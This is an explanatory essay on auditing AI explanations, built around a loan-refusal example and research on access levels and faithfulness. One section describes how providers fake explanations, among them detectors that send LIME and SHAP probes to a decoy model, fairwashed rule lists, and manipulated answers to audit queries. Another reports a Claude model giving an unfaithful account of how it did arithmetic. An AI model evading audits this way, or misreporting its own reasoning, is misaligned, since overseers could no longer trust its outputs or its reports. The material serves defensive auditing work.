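# Access to source code, training data and staff when auditing AI explanations

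## What AI explanations claim, and what an assessor can be given to check them

An AI explanation is a statement of why an AI system produced a particular output. It may come from the system itself, from a separate method run on it afterwards, or from the provider, meaning the organisation that built or runs the system. Demand for explanations grew around automated decisions about people in lending, welfare and health care, and around forensic software whose results are used in criminal courts. Part of that demand is legal. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US standards agency NIST, cites the Fair Credit Reporting Act in the United States and the General Data Protection Regulation in the European Union. An explanation can be wrong, and the person who receives it can rarely tell, so checking it falls to an assessor,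 meaning a person or body outside the provider, such as an auditor, a regulator, a court expert, a researcher or a journalist.

Suppose a lender uses a machine-learning model to score loan applications, and writes to a refused applicant that the reason was low income. An assessor suspects that the applicant's postcode, which was also on the form, decided it, but the letter would read the same in either case. Postcodes often track ethnicity, so a refusal over the postcode might be unlawful discrimination, while a refusal over income would be ordinary lending.

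### Data, code and weights

The lender's model is a mathematical function, written as *f* in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022), which also uses a refused loan as its running example. The input is an application in the form of a list of numbers *x*, with one entry each for income, age and perhaps dozens or hundreds of other properties. The output is a decision *y* = *f*(*x*), which may be a plain yes or no, or a risk score that the lender turns into a yes or no.

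The developers produce *f* by training rather than writing it by hand. They collect past loans, pair each with its outcome, and run a training program on the pairs. Many models are neural networks, which are layers of simple connected processing units. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, the training algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between units when the network makes mistakes. These strengths are called the weights. The developers stop training when the network's outputs fit the past cases well.

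Training data, code and weights are separate objects, and an assessor may get one without the others. The training data are the past loans. The code comprises the programs that cleaned the data, ran the training and now run the finished model. The weights are the numbers that training produced. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires developers who call an AI system open source to release its code and weights, but for the data it accepts a description detailed enough that a skilled person could build "a substantially equivalent system". An assessor may learn from such a description that postcode was an input, but would need the records themselves to see how refusals were distributed across postcodes.

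In a hand-written eligibility program, the decision rule is in the code, so an assessor could read a line that penalised certain postcodes. In a trained model, the code may treat every input alike while the weights penalise those postcodes, because the lending history contained that penalty. The training data are not enough to identify the rule either. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the same data can yield many different models, depending on the architecture, settings and learning algorithm, and that these models can differ in accuracy and fairness.

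Large language models, which generate text, are built the same way on a far larger scale. In pre-training, developers run the model through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. In post-training, they refine the result, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer. Customers usually use a system that combines one or more models with filters, search tools and an interface.

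The lender's system also has parts outside *f*. A cut-off turns scores into decisions, and a programmer may have hard-coded a minimum income. If the applicant's income was below that minimum, the letter is true whatever *f* does with postcodes, but an assessor who studied only the model would miss the minimum.

### Four kinds of explanation

Most explanations of scoring models are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method computes them after the model's decision. Bordt and colleagues write this method as an algorithm *E*, which takes the application *x* and the decision *y* and returns the explanation *E*(*x*, *y*). The algorithm has access to the model *f*, and in some cases to the training data. The usual methods explain one decision at a time, because there is no general way to summarise everything a complex model does.

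A feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to the output. The best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. For the loan, they might attribute most of the fall in the applicant's score to low income and very little to the postcode. SHAP calculates these contributions by comparing the applicant with a set of other cases, called the reference data, so the results depend partly on who is in that set.

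A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision, for example that the applicant would have received the loan with an income 10,000 euros higher. The method searches for a point *x*′ close to *x* for which *f*(*x*′) differs from *f*(*x*). Such an explanation can be true even if the same applicant, on the same income, would also have received the loan at another address, so it does not resolve an assessor's suspicion that address affected the decision.

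Language models can provide a kind of explanation that scoring models lack, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. This is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. If the lender had a language model read the applications, the model might write that the monthly instalment would take half the applicant's income, and that the lender should therefore refuse the application.

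An account drawn from the model's internals starts instead from the activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it processes an input. For the loan, it might state that the model represented the applicant's neighbourhood as a poor risk when it produced the refusal. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes one way to produce such accounts. One copy of the model turns activations into text, a second copy tries to rebuild the activations from the text alone, and both are trained to make the rebuilt activations closely match the originals. The resulting text can still be false. In one instance it described the input as containing phrases, such as "Wearing my white jacket", that were not there.

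The lender's letter is a statement from the provider, not any of these, and it may rest on a SHAP calculation or on a clerk's guess. It also makes a stronger claim than the methods support. "The reason was low income" implies that nothing else on the form mattered much. An attribution supports only the claim that low income was relevant to the refusal, which will be true of almost any model that uses income.

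### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones, and most later work relies on this distinction. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its output. Either property can occur without the other. For example, a text generator trained on explanations written by people will produce convincing reasons for a model's decisions, with no guarantee that those reasons have anything to do with the model. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who relies on the stated reasons behind a prediction of reoffending. Low income is about the most plausible reason a bank could offer, so an assessor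 learns almost nothing from its plausibility about whether it is faithful.

Faithfulness comes in degrees. Phillips and colleagues allow that a short explanation may leave out detail that only specialists could use, and no letter to an applicant could list hundreds of inputs. But some omissions make an explanation false. For the loan, a workable test is whether the missing factor would have changed the outcome. If another postcode would have brought approval, a letter that mentions only income is unfaithful, even though income did count. Reasoning traces raise the same difficulty. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes traces that convince readers because they set out a valid path to the answer, but that omit factors that influenced that answer.

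All this concerns whether the explanation is true of the system, which Phillips and colleagues call "explanation accuracy". They distinguish this from "decision accuracy", which is whether the output is true. A correct output can come with an inaccurate explanation. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked a Claude model to add 36 and 59 and followed the computation inside it. They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the total and another that worked out the last digit. The model correctly answered 95, but when they asked how it had reached the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

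A loan refusal rests on a prediction that the applicant would fail to repay. That prediction can be right or wrong regardless of whether the refusal letter explains it accurately. For example, the applicant could have been going to default, but the letter would still be false if it gave another reason when the model had relied on the postcode. A lender that answers a complaint about its reasons by citing its model's low error rate defends its decisions but doesn't show that its explanation is accurate. The error rate is also an incomplete defence of the decisions, because nobody observes whether refused applicants would have repaid.

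The accuracy of outputs is easier to measure than the accuracy of explanations. Phillips and colleagues observed in 2021 that standard measures existed for outputs, while researchers were still developing them for explanations. Progress since then has been limited, at least for language models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats faithfulness as an open problem because researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, and the indirect tests they use rest on different assumptions and can give results that vary by task or model.

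### Kinds of access

What an assessor can find out depends on what the provider hands over. The table below shows the scheme from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), with loan examples added. An "attack" here is an input designed to make the system fail, and a gradient measures how much the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly.

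| Access | What the assessor gets | What it permits | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and see outputs | Test sets; attacks by hand or by trial and error | Send the same form with a different postcode |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | The same, with attacks guided by those probabilities | See how far the score moves, even if the decision stays the same |
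| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to retrain the model | Gradient-based attacks; study of internal mechanisms; fine-tuning | Trace how the postcode affects the score inside the model |
| Outside-the-box | Source code, training data, documents, internal test results, deployment details | Review of methods and data; tests that complement the provider's own | Look up whether the developers ever tested for postcode effects |

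White-box access includes grey-box access, which includes black-box access. Outside-the-box access is separate from all three. An assessor who has every document but cannot query the model cannot test it, and one who has all the weights may not know which loans were used in training. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car and access to the weights to inspecting every component. Outside-the-box access would then be like seeing the factory's design files.

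Providers worry that model weights will leak. To address this, Casper and colleagues describe what they call de facto white-box access, in which the assessor can run any analysis on the model indirectly, for instance through an interface to the provider's servers, but cannot copy the weights.

Researchers define "white-box" access differently. Cen and Alur include access to the source code and training procedure, which Casper and colleagues class as "outside-the-box". The narrower sense is more useful for checking explanations, because weights show what a model does with a postcode, while code shows how the developers built the model. Researchers also disagree about whether black-box access is enough. Casper and colleagues argue that it is not, while Cen and Alur defend it as the necessary minimum. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, find that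 the answer depends on the audit task.

Assessors can also be given access to staff. Files seldom record why a developer kept the postcode as an input, or what happened when a colleague objected. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, expect auditors to interview staff to verify information and pursue topics that the documents cover poorly. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) groups interviews with walkthroughs and incident records as "operational" information, which is relevant to whether controls work in practice.

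Developers can also provide technical help, which Casper and colleagues treat as a form of outside-the-box access. They cite Anthropic's comment, about an early outside evaluation of its models by the nonprofit METR, that the company could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Casper and colleagues also warn that letting a developer influence an audit freely undermines the audit's independence. A developer's answers in an interview are also explanations from the provider, so they need checking just as the letter did. Domain experts need not come from the provider. An experienced loan officer, for example, can judge whether that income would normally lead to a refusal.

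### Who checks, and against whose interests

Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true, and "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a system's properties. Checking the reasons given in the lender's letter is verification. It is narrower than evaluating the model for fairness, and a model could pass a fairness evaluation even if the lender sent out false reasons.

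Cen and Alur distinguish auditors by who engages them. An internal auditor comes from within the organisation, like a bank's own model-validation team. An external auditor is independent, but the organisation hires it and agrees the scope by contract. A third-party auditor has no such contract, and this group includes regulators, journalists and non-profits. Brundage and colleagues use "third party" more loosely, to include firms that the audited company pays. The stricter usage has the advantage of separating those firms from auditors the company does not pay.

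Assessors with more access tend to have less independence. The lender's internal team can usually see everything but reports to the lender's management, while a journalist reports to nobody at the bank but may have only the public application form. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's, in an attempt to combine access with independence. Goyal and colleagues contrast their significant access with the greater independence of assessors who stay outside.

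How far an assessor can rely on an explanation also depends on whether the parties' interests align. Bordt and colleagues call a setting cooperative when everyone involved wants the same thing. This is true of developers debugging their own model, and largely true of a company building a skin-cancer tool with the doctors who will use it. A misleading explanation would hurt all of them, so they will look for a better method. A setting is adversarial when the parties' interests conflict, as between a bank and an applicant it has refused. The bank chooses the method that produces the explanation, and it knows that the applicant may use the explanation to contest the decision. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations, though useful to developers, are pointless or even harmful in adversarial settings.

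Their division between cooperative and adversarial settings is a little too clean. A bank whose model did refuse an applicant over income has good reason to want a faithful explanation, and so shares the assessor's interest. But the assessor cannot know at the outset which kind of bank this is, and has to treat the setting as adversarial until the evidence shows otherwise. The bank's developers would trust a SHAP calculation when looking for a bug, but the assessor has to treat the same calculation as a claim by an interested party. Unless the bank agrees to give more access or the law compels it, the assessor starts with only what any applicant can do, which is fill in a form and receive a decision.

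## What queries alone can establish

Anyone who can fill in the lender's form can submit it twice, changing one answer. Campaigners have long tested for discrimination this way. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) describe the nightclub version in *The Bouncer Problem*, where several people who differ only in, say, skin colour try to get past the same bouncer. If he lets in some and not others, they may have a case against the club. The same procedure can test explanations, and the provider only has to answer the queries.

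### Testing a stated reason

The assessor first works out what must happen if the explanation is true. If the applicant was refused the loan because of low income, raising the income should lead to approval, and changing only the address should not.

Next the assessor needs cases. The applicant's own form is the obvious one, but it reveals nothing about the lender's other letters. A wider check needs other forms, preferably real past applications from people close to the cut-off, because someone far below it will fail whatever the assessor changes. The assessor sends each form as it stands, changes one input, sends it again and compares the two decisions. Because everything else on the form stayed the same, a different decision shows that the changed input made the difference. Records of past decisions can seldom show that. (A language model may answer the same question differently twice,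 so there the assessor has to send each version many times and compare the rates.)

For the refused applicant, two altered forms can produce four results.

| Higher income, same postcode | Same income, other postcode | What follows for the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Refused | It passes this test |
| Approved | Approved | Income mattered, but so did the postcode, which the letter omits |
| Refused | Approved | It is false, unless a larger rise in income would also bring approval |
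| Refused | Refused | Nothing yet: the assessor has to change both inputs at once |

The last row is easy to misread. Suppose the model refuses everyone below a certain income and everyone from certain postcodes. An applicant who falls into both groups will still be refused if only the income or only the postcode is changed, and an assessor who stopped there might conclude that the postcode played no part. The applicant could act on the letter, earn more and be refused again. Changing both inputs together shows that both matter, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A form with 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs.

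An assessor who sees only a yes or no can also miss small effects. If a bad postcode takes thirty points off the score, the decision changes only for applicants within thirty points of the cut-off, whereas an assessor who could see scores would notice the drop on every form. Related inputs can also hide an effect. The model may infer the neighbourhood from a telephone prefix or the nearest branch, so changing the postcode alone does nothing, even though the applicant's address determined the decision.

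### How much a clean result proves

One pair of forms can refute the letter, but showing that postcodes don't matter to the lender's decisions in general takes many pairs, and even then the result is only an upper bound on how much they matter.

Suppose a change of postcode would alter the decision for a share *p* of all applicants. If the assessor draws *n* applicants at random and tests each, the chance of seeing no altered decision is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* for large *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If no decision changes in 300 tests, the upper bound is therefore about 1%, and if none changes in 3,000, it is about 0.1%. For a lender that decides 200,000 applications a year, a rate of 0.1% would mean 200 applications affected.

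The bound holds only for the kind of case that the assessor sampled. If one applicant in 5,000 comes from a small district whose applicants the model always refuses, a random draw of 3,000 applications has a 55% chance of including nobody from there. An assessor who already suspected a problem in that district could sample it directly and would need only a few dozen applications, but one who didn't would probably miss it. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Here the assumptions are that the sample represents the people who matter and that the system treats the assessor's queries like anyone else's.

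Cen and Alur, who treat audits as statistical hypothesis tests, argue that evidence can justify rejecting the presumption that a system complies with a rule, but failing to reject it is not a statistically significant finding of compliance. They say lawmakers tend to overlook this difference. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, calls for "statistically significant" audits without specifying which presumption they should test.

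Queries work best for questions about averages. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with known fairness gaps, meaning differences between two groups in the model's average prediction. They then trained a second network to estimate each gap from between 4 and 100 queries. When this second network was reasonably large, more queries cut its average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. They suggest this is because the gap is a difference between average outputs, so the outputs already contain it. The reason for one applicant's refusal isn't an average, so this result doesn't extend to the letter.

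### Two systems judged by their outputs

Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells hospitals a model that scores inpatients for the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic did not disclose how the model worked but told customers how accurate it was. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked that claim at the University of Michigan's hospitals by comparing the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays with whether the patient developed sepsis.

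Their main measure was the probability that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the threshold they examined, the model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and about seven in eight alerts were false. To refute Epic's figures, the team needed patient records, which the hospital already had, and a claim precise enough to test. They did not need the code, the weights or an explanation of why the model did badly.

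Outside analysis was less successful with COMPAS, a risk score that American courts have used in bail and sentencing decisions, including in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and compared them with later arrests. In *Machine Bias* (2016), it reported that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. It also found that race was linked to higher scores after adjusting for age and criminal history. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups.

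Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of the COMPAS formula from the same kind of data. The scores did not seem to depend linearly on age, although the developer had said they did. After allowing for a curved relationship with age, they found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history, which contradicted ProPublica's analysis. They could not rule out any other dependence on race because they lacked many of the questionnaire answers that go into the scores.

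None of these analysts could submit their own inputs to COMPAS, so they had to infer a formula from its scores for defendants in one county, with much of the input missing. If they had been able to query it, they could have entered one invented defendant at every age from 18 to 70 and seen in an afternoon how the score changed with age. COMPAS is therefore better evidence against relying on observed outputs than against relying on queries. Queries would not have settled everything, though, because race is not an input to the score. Nobody could have tested its effect by changing one entry, and people would still have disputed whether other answers stand in for race.

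### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues list five limits of audits that rely on queries alone. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company carries out such audits, answered each of them in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe.

The first objection to relying on queries is that they cannot produce a general understanding of a system. There are too many possible inputs to try, so auditors use rules of thumb to choose the relevant ones and miss rare failures, such as those set off by hidden triggers. O'Neil replies that she takes all the historical data she can get and looks at how the system treated actual people, rather than using rules of thumb or invented inputs.

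That is a good answer where the question is harm, but the access it defends goes beyond queries, because her data come from the companies, either voluntarily or because a regulator insists. A company that supplies the records may also be able to choose them. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) points out that common fairness measures depend on the sample under audit, and cites a technique for picking a sample that appears fair while staying close to the biased original. Historical data are also limited for checking explanations, because they rarely contain two applicants who differ only in their postcode.

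Casper and colleagues also object that an auditor who can only query a system cannot study its components separately and can offer little help with repairs. O'Neil accepts both points but denies that they are flaws. She says an auditor decides whether something is going wrong, and finding the fault is an engineer's job. Combining the two roles would create a conflict of interest, she argues, because an auditor who sold repairs would have a reason to find repairable problems. Her argument is the stronger one as far as the verdict is concerned. If queries show that every application below a certain income fails, the letter's reason holds up whether the minimum is in the model or in a line of code.

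O'Neil's argument is weaker on misleading results. Casper and colleagues warn that a system may pass statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning stays biased, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on the test cases. O'Neil answers that she doesn't care what the reasoning looks like as long as the system consistently passes, ideally against a battery of tests. However many tests are in the battery, evidence of consistent passing is still subject to the 3/*n* bound. The reason given in a letter is also a claim about the system's reasoning, and an auditor who ignores that reasoning can't tell whether the claim is true.

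O'Neil agrees with the remaining point, that black-box explanation methods are often unreliable, and goes further, calling explanations of algorithms "almost always nonsense". Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors need to see inside the system, while O'Neil concludes that they should stop asking how an algorithm reaches its decisions and test whether it hurts people. Most of the five points therefore reflect a disagreement about what an audit is for. O'Neil's method can show whether a lender's refusals fall unfairly on one group, but it is not designed to show whether a particular applicant was given the true reason for a refusal.

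Cen and Alur take a middle position and defend black-box access as the minimum. They consider evidence from queries more conclusive than evidence from the training data, training procedure or architecture, because a query tests the specific model the provider uses. An auditor can also run the same queries before deployment, after a redesign and on a competitor's system, while learning few trade secrets. For Local Law 144, which requires a comparison of selection rates between groups, they see no clear need for more than black-box access.

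Cen and Alur accept that queries are not always enough. Queries cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and may not give an injured person what is needed for legal redress. A test of overall compliance also may not show whether the model behaved unreasonably in a specific case, which is what the applicant wants to know.

### Explanations made to pass

So far the lender has been careless at worst. A dishonest lender can construct explanations that fit everything an applicant is able to check.

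Le Merrer and Trédan describe how a lender could hide its use of postcodes. The lender computes the decision with its real model, which uses the postcode. It then finds a lawful rule, one that ignores postcodes, that gives the same decision for this applicant, and explains that rule instead. Such rules are plentiful because exactly half of all possible lawful rules agree with any given yes-or-no decision. If the real model is a decision tree, the lender can delete each question about postcodes and put in its place the branch that the applicant would have followed. The resulting explanation matches both the form and the decision. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that nobody can detect the lie from a single explanation.

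Several queries can reveal that a model relies on a forbidden input. If two applicants match on every lawful input but get different decisions, the model must have used a forbidden one. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such applicants an incoherent pair, and prove that every model that relies on a forbidden input has at least one such pair, while a lawful model has none. To measure how hard these pairs are to find, they trained 30 neural networks on the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 bank customers, and treated employment, age, foreign status and a combined entry for sex and marital status as forbidden. They then swapped these values between real customers. Swapping all four changed the decision in 4.25% of cases on average, and swapping only the entry for sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%.

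From this they calculate that a tester who wanted 99% confidence would need 160 pairs to check all four inputs together and 2,555 to check sex and marital status alone. (The average rates imply fewer, about 106 and 1,700.) They take these figures as proof that such lies are hard to detect in practice. They are surely right about a refused applicant, especially since the lender can block anyone who sends too many forms. But a regulator with an automated connection to the model could easily test 2,555 pairs. How hard it is to catch the lie therefore depends less on the number of pairs needed than on whether the lender has to keep answering.

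An assessor can compute new explanations with LIME or SHAP instead of using the lender's, since both methods need only queries. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* by Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) shows how a provider can defeat this too. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, collects the model's answers, and fits a simple formula whose coefficients serve as the explanation. SHAP replaces some of the case's values with values from the reference data. With both methods, many of the altered copies look unlike any real person's record, and a program can learn to recognise them.

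Slack and colleagues trained such a detector and combined it with a deliberately racist model, *f*. If an input *x* looks like a real record, the combined system returns the racist decision, *f*(*x*). Otherwise it returns ψ(*x*), the output of a harmless decoy rule. They tested this on the records of 6,172 defendants from the COMPAS data, using an *f* that relied only on race. LIME ranked the decoy's irrelevant input as the most important one for every defendant in the test set. The method worked less well against SHAP, but it still kept race from ranking first for 84% of them.

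The trick has weaknesses that an assessor can exploit. The version built to fool SHAP matched the original racist decisions on only 75% to 91% of test records, depending on the dataset, so a provider using it would lose some of the behaviour it wanted to hide. Wrappers built against LIME did not work against SHAP, so an assessor who uses several methods and doesn't announce which is harder to deceive. The simple paired test should also work well, because a real record with only the race changed still looks real, and the system would probably answer it with *f*.

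A provider can also hand over a simplified model that supposedly explains the whole system. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines its title word as promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. The paper's program searches through short lists of if-then rules and scores each list on how often it disagrees with the real model, how unequally it treats two groups, and how long it is. In one test, on American census data, the real model predicted whether someone earns over $50,000, and its rate of positive predictions differed by 0.13 between men and women. The program found a rule list that matched 91% of the model's decisions with a gap of only 0.058. Sex fell from the second most influential input in the real model to the least influential in the rule list. The program was also used to justify individual decisions. At the strongest fairness setting,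 it found a rule with no measured unfairness to justify the decision on each rejected woman in the test.

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that a fairwashed explanation can justify later unfair decisions about people it was not built for, and that it transfers between models. They infer that detection will be difficult. An assessor who can query the real model can still check where the substitute disagrees with it. The 9% of cases where the rule list and the model disagree cannot be spread evenly, since those disagreements shrink the gap between men and women. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes a detection method that compares how well the substitute matches the model in different subgroups. A large disparity suggests fairwashing, but some disparity is inevitable with any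 imperfect simplification, so the method cannot confirm it.

Newer work reports better detection, at least for attributions. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) present a method called AXE in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. AXE tries to predict the model's decision using only the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, based on what the model decided for the most similar real cases. If race drives the decisions and the explanation names something irrelevant, the prediction fails. AXE uses no artificial records, so a detector like that of Slack and colleagues has nothing to recognise. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues report that AXE caught this kind of manipulation every time.

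In the loan example, the assessor needs a supply of realistic applications as well as the ability to query the model. An input can also predict a decision without causing it. If low income and living in a poor district are strongly correlated, income will predict refusals that the model based on postcodes. Changing one input at a time distinguishes the effect of income from that of postcode, which is a reason to use both tests.

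All of these methods assume that the answers come from the real model. Goyal and colleagues simulated a dishonest developer who sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a similar case that had received the opposite decision. A detector that saw only decisions did no better than guessing, however many queries it had, scoring 0.50 on the scale used for the sepsis model. Seeing the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, seeing the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and seeing the one nearest the input added 0.05.

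Cen and Alur write that the results of black-box audits "are guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. That holds only if the provider cannot tell an assessor's queries from a customer's, or does not want to. They leave protection against manipulation to future work, and a year later *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) described audits that withstand advanced manipulation as an open challenge.

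### Whether to ignore the explanation

Bordt and colleagues argue that if explanations are this easy to fake, an examiner might do better not to read them. An examiner must be able to query the model to find out whether an explanation has anything to do with the decision. But an examiner who can query the model can also test it directly for discrimination, using tests that the provider didn't design, so the explanation is redundant.

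They support this with experiments on how much freedom a provider has even without cheating. On a medical dataset about diabetes, they trained two models of different types that agreed on 94% of their predictions. SHAP could still give different explanations for the two, even for a patient about whom both models agreed. On the German Credit data, a standard model had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals generated from one model for a typical customer worked on another model. SHAP explanations of a breast-cancer classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

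Only the last of these suggests that the explanations themselves are poor. Two models can agree on 94% of cases but work quite differently, in which case faithful explanations of them should differ. Rawal and colleagues make this one of their principles for judging explanations. A counterfactual also describes only one model, so its failure on another doesn't make it false. The experiments do show that the lender has discretion over the explanations it gives. It chooses the model, the explanation method and its settings, and for SHAP also the reference data, and it can defend each choice as reasonable.

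A lender that can choose which counterfactual to give can mislead an applicant with a true one. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group and tells a rejected applicant only that they would have got the loan with twice the income. Only a query about something the bank did not mention will reveal the favouritism.

Bordt and colleagues are right up to this point, and an assessor should trust the query results over the letter. But their argument covers discrimination, not whether the letter is true. An examiner who ignored the letters would pass a fair lender that gave false reasons for its decisions, even if its applicants spent years raising their incomes to no effect.

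The letter also helps the assessor because it commits the lender to a reason. An assessor facing a model with hundreds of inputs has no obvious place to start, but can test a stated reason with a handful of queries that could prove it wrong. If they do, the assessor has learned something about the model and also that the lender gave a wrong reason.

Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question how much of what matters legally an examiner can assess through queries. Queries plainly cannot establish some of it. Suppose the paired tests show that changing the postcode reverses the decision for 2% of applicants. That result would be the same whether the model learned the pattern from old lending records or a programmer typed in a list of districts, and whether the bank's staff never noticed the pattern or discussed it and left it in. Courts may care a good deal about these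 differences because, as Cen and Alur observe, intent is a factor in assigning blame under much of US law. The source of the pattern will also matter to whoever has to fix it, since an engineer can quickly delete a typed-in list, but a pattern in the lending records may come back each time the bank retrains the model.

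## Reading the source code

An assessor who suspects that a programmer typed in a list of districts can look for the list in the source code, the text that programmers write and a computer translates into a program it can run. *Declaration of Nathaniel Adams and Jeanna Matthews* (2021), a statement by two software experts in a federal criminal case, compares reading source code to studying the blueprints of a house instead of walking through the rooms.

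A lender's system consists of several programs, and an assessor who asks for "the source code" may receive only one of them.

| Code | What it does with a loan application | What it can reveal about the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Turns the form into the numbers that the model receives | Whether the postcode enters under another name, such as "regional index" |
| Training | Fits the model to past loans | Which inputs the developers allowed, and what they optimised for |
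| Decision rules | Turn the score into a yes or no | Cut-offs, minimum incomes and overrides |
| Explanation program | Calculates the reasons and writes the letter | Which model it explains, with which settings, and which reasons it leaves out |
| Logging | Records what happened | Whether anyone can reconstruct the decision later |

Auditors can easily overlook the code that prepares the data. If it replaces a blank income field with zero, the model will refuse an applicant who skipped the question, and the letter will give low income as the reason. Training code usually matters less when auditing a single letter. But for language models, it includes the program that rewards outputs during post-training, and a mistake there can teach the model the wrong behaviour.

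### A review of the lender's program

The assessor first builds the program and runs it. Adams and Matthews ask for a copy that will build and run on an ordinary computer, with permission to install analysis tools. The assessor then feeds in some past applications and compares the results with the lender's records. If they differ, the lender has handed over the wrong version or left something out, and the assessor has little reason to read further until the lender explains the difference.

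Next the assessor takes the refused applicant's form and follows it through. A tool called a debugger runs a program one line at a time and displays every value as it changes. In simplified form, the lender's program might look like this:

```
1  applicant = prepare(form)
2  score = model.predict(applicant)
3  if applicant.postcode in DISTRICT_LIST:
4      score = score - 40
5  decision = "approve" if score >= 600 else "refuse"
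6  reasons = explain(model, applicant, reference_data)
7  if decision == "refuse":
8      send_letter(applicant, top(reasons))
9  log(applicant.id, score, decision)
```

Suppose the model gives the applicant 625 points, enough for approval. Line 4 then takes off 40 because of the postcode, and line 5 refuses the loan. Line 6 explains only the model's score, before the deduction. It correctly identifies low income as the input that lowered that score most, so the letter gives low income as the reason for the refusal. This could happen without anyone lying, for example if one programmer wrote line 6 and, years later, another added lines 3 and 4. An auditor couldn't find the deduction in the log either, because line 9 records only the final 585.

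A paired query would have exposed the rule only if the assessor had happened to test someone from a listed district, whereas line 3 shows that it applies to every district on the list. The list is probably stored in a settings file or a database, where the lender can change it without editing the program, so the assessor also needs the settings from the day of the refusal.

Tracing one case covers only the lines of code that this applicant's form reached. To find other overrides, the assessor can use a search tool to list every place where the program changes the score or the decision, then check which of those changes the explanation program takes into account. Some branches will be leftovers that no application reaches any more, so the assessor should also run past applications through the program to see how often each branch takes effect. The decoy that Slack and colleagues used against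 LIME and SHAP would show up in the search as a branch that chooses between two models.

The settings of the explanation method need the same attention. For a model that adds up weighted inputs, SHAP gives input *i* the contribution *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ), where *w*ᵢ is the weight, *x*ᵢ the applicant's value and *m*ᵢ the average in the reference data. Suppose the model itself now penalises postcodes. It adds 2 points for every 1,000 euros of income and deducts 40 for living in certain districts. The applicant earns 30,000 euros and lives in one of those districts.

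| Reference data | Average income | Share from penalised districts | Contribution of income | Contribution of postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 45,000 | 10% | −30 | −36 |
| Applicants from the same district | 35,000 | 100% | −10 | 0 |

With the first set, the letter would have to name the postcode. With the second, it would name income, and the explanation would assign the postcode no effect, however large the deduction for it. This happens with any model, because replacing a postcode with an identical one from the reference data changes nothing. The lender could defend the second set as a comparison of like with like. The applicant cannot tell from the letter which set the lender used, but an assessor can find out from the code that loads the reference data.

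### A DNA program that discarded evidence

A sound method can still fail if the software implements it incorrectly. The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2021) reports that in a 2021 New Jersey murder case involving DNA software, an appeals court cited advice from the US president's scientific advisers that independent evaluators should check both whether the methods are valid and whether the software implements them correctly.

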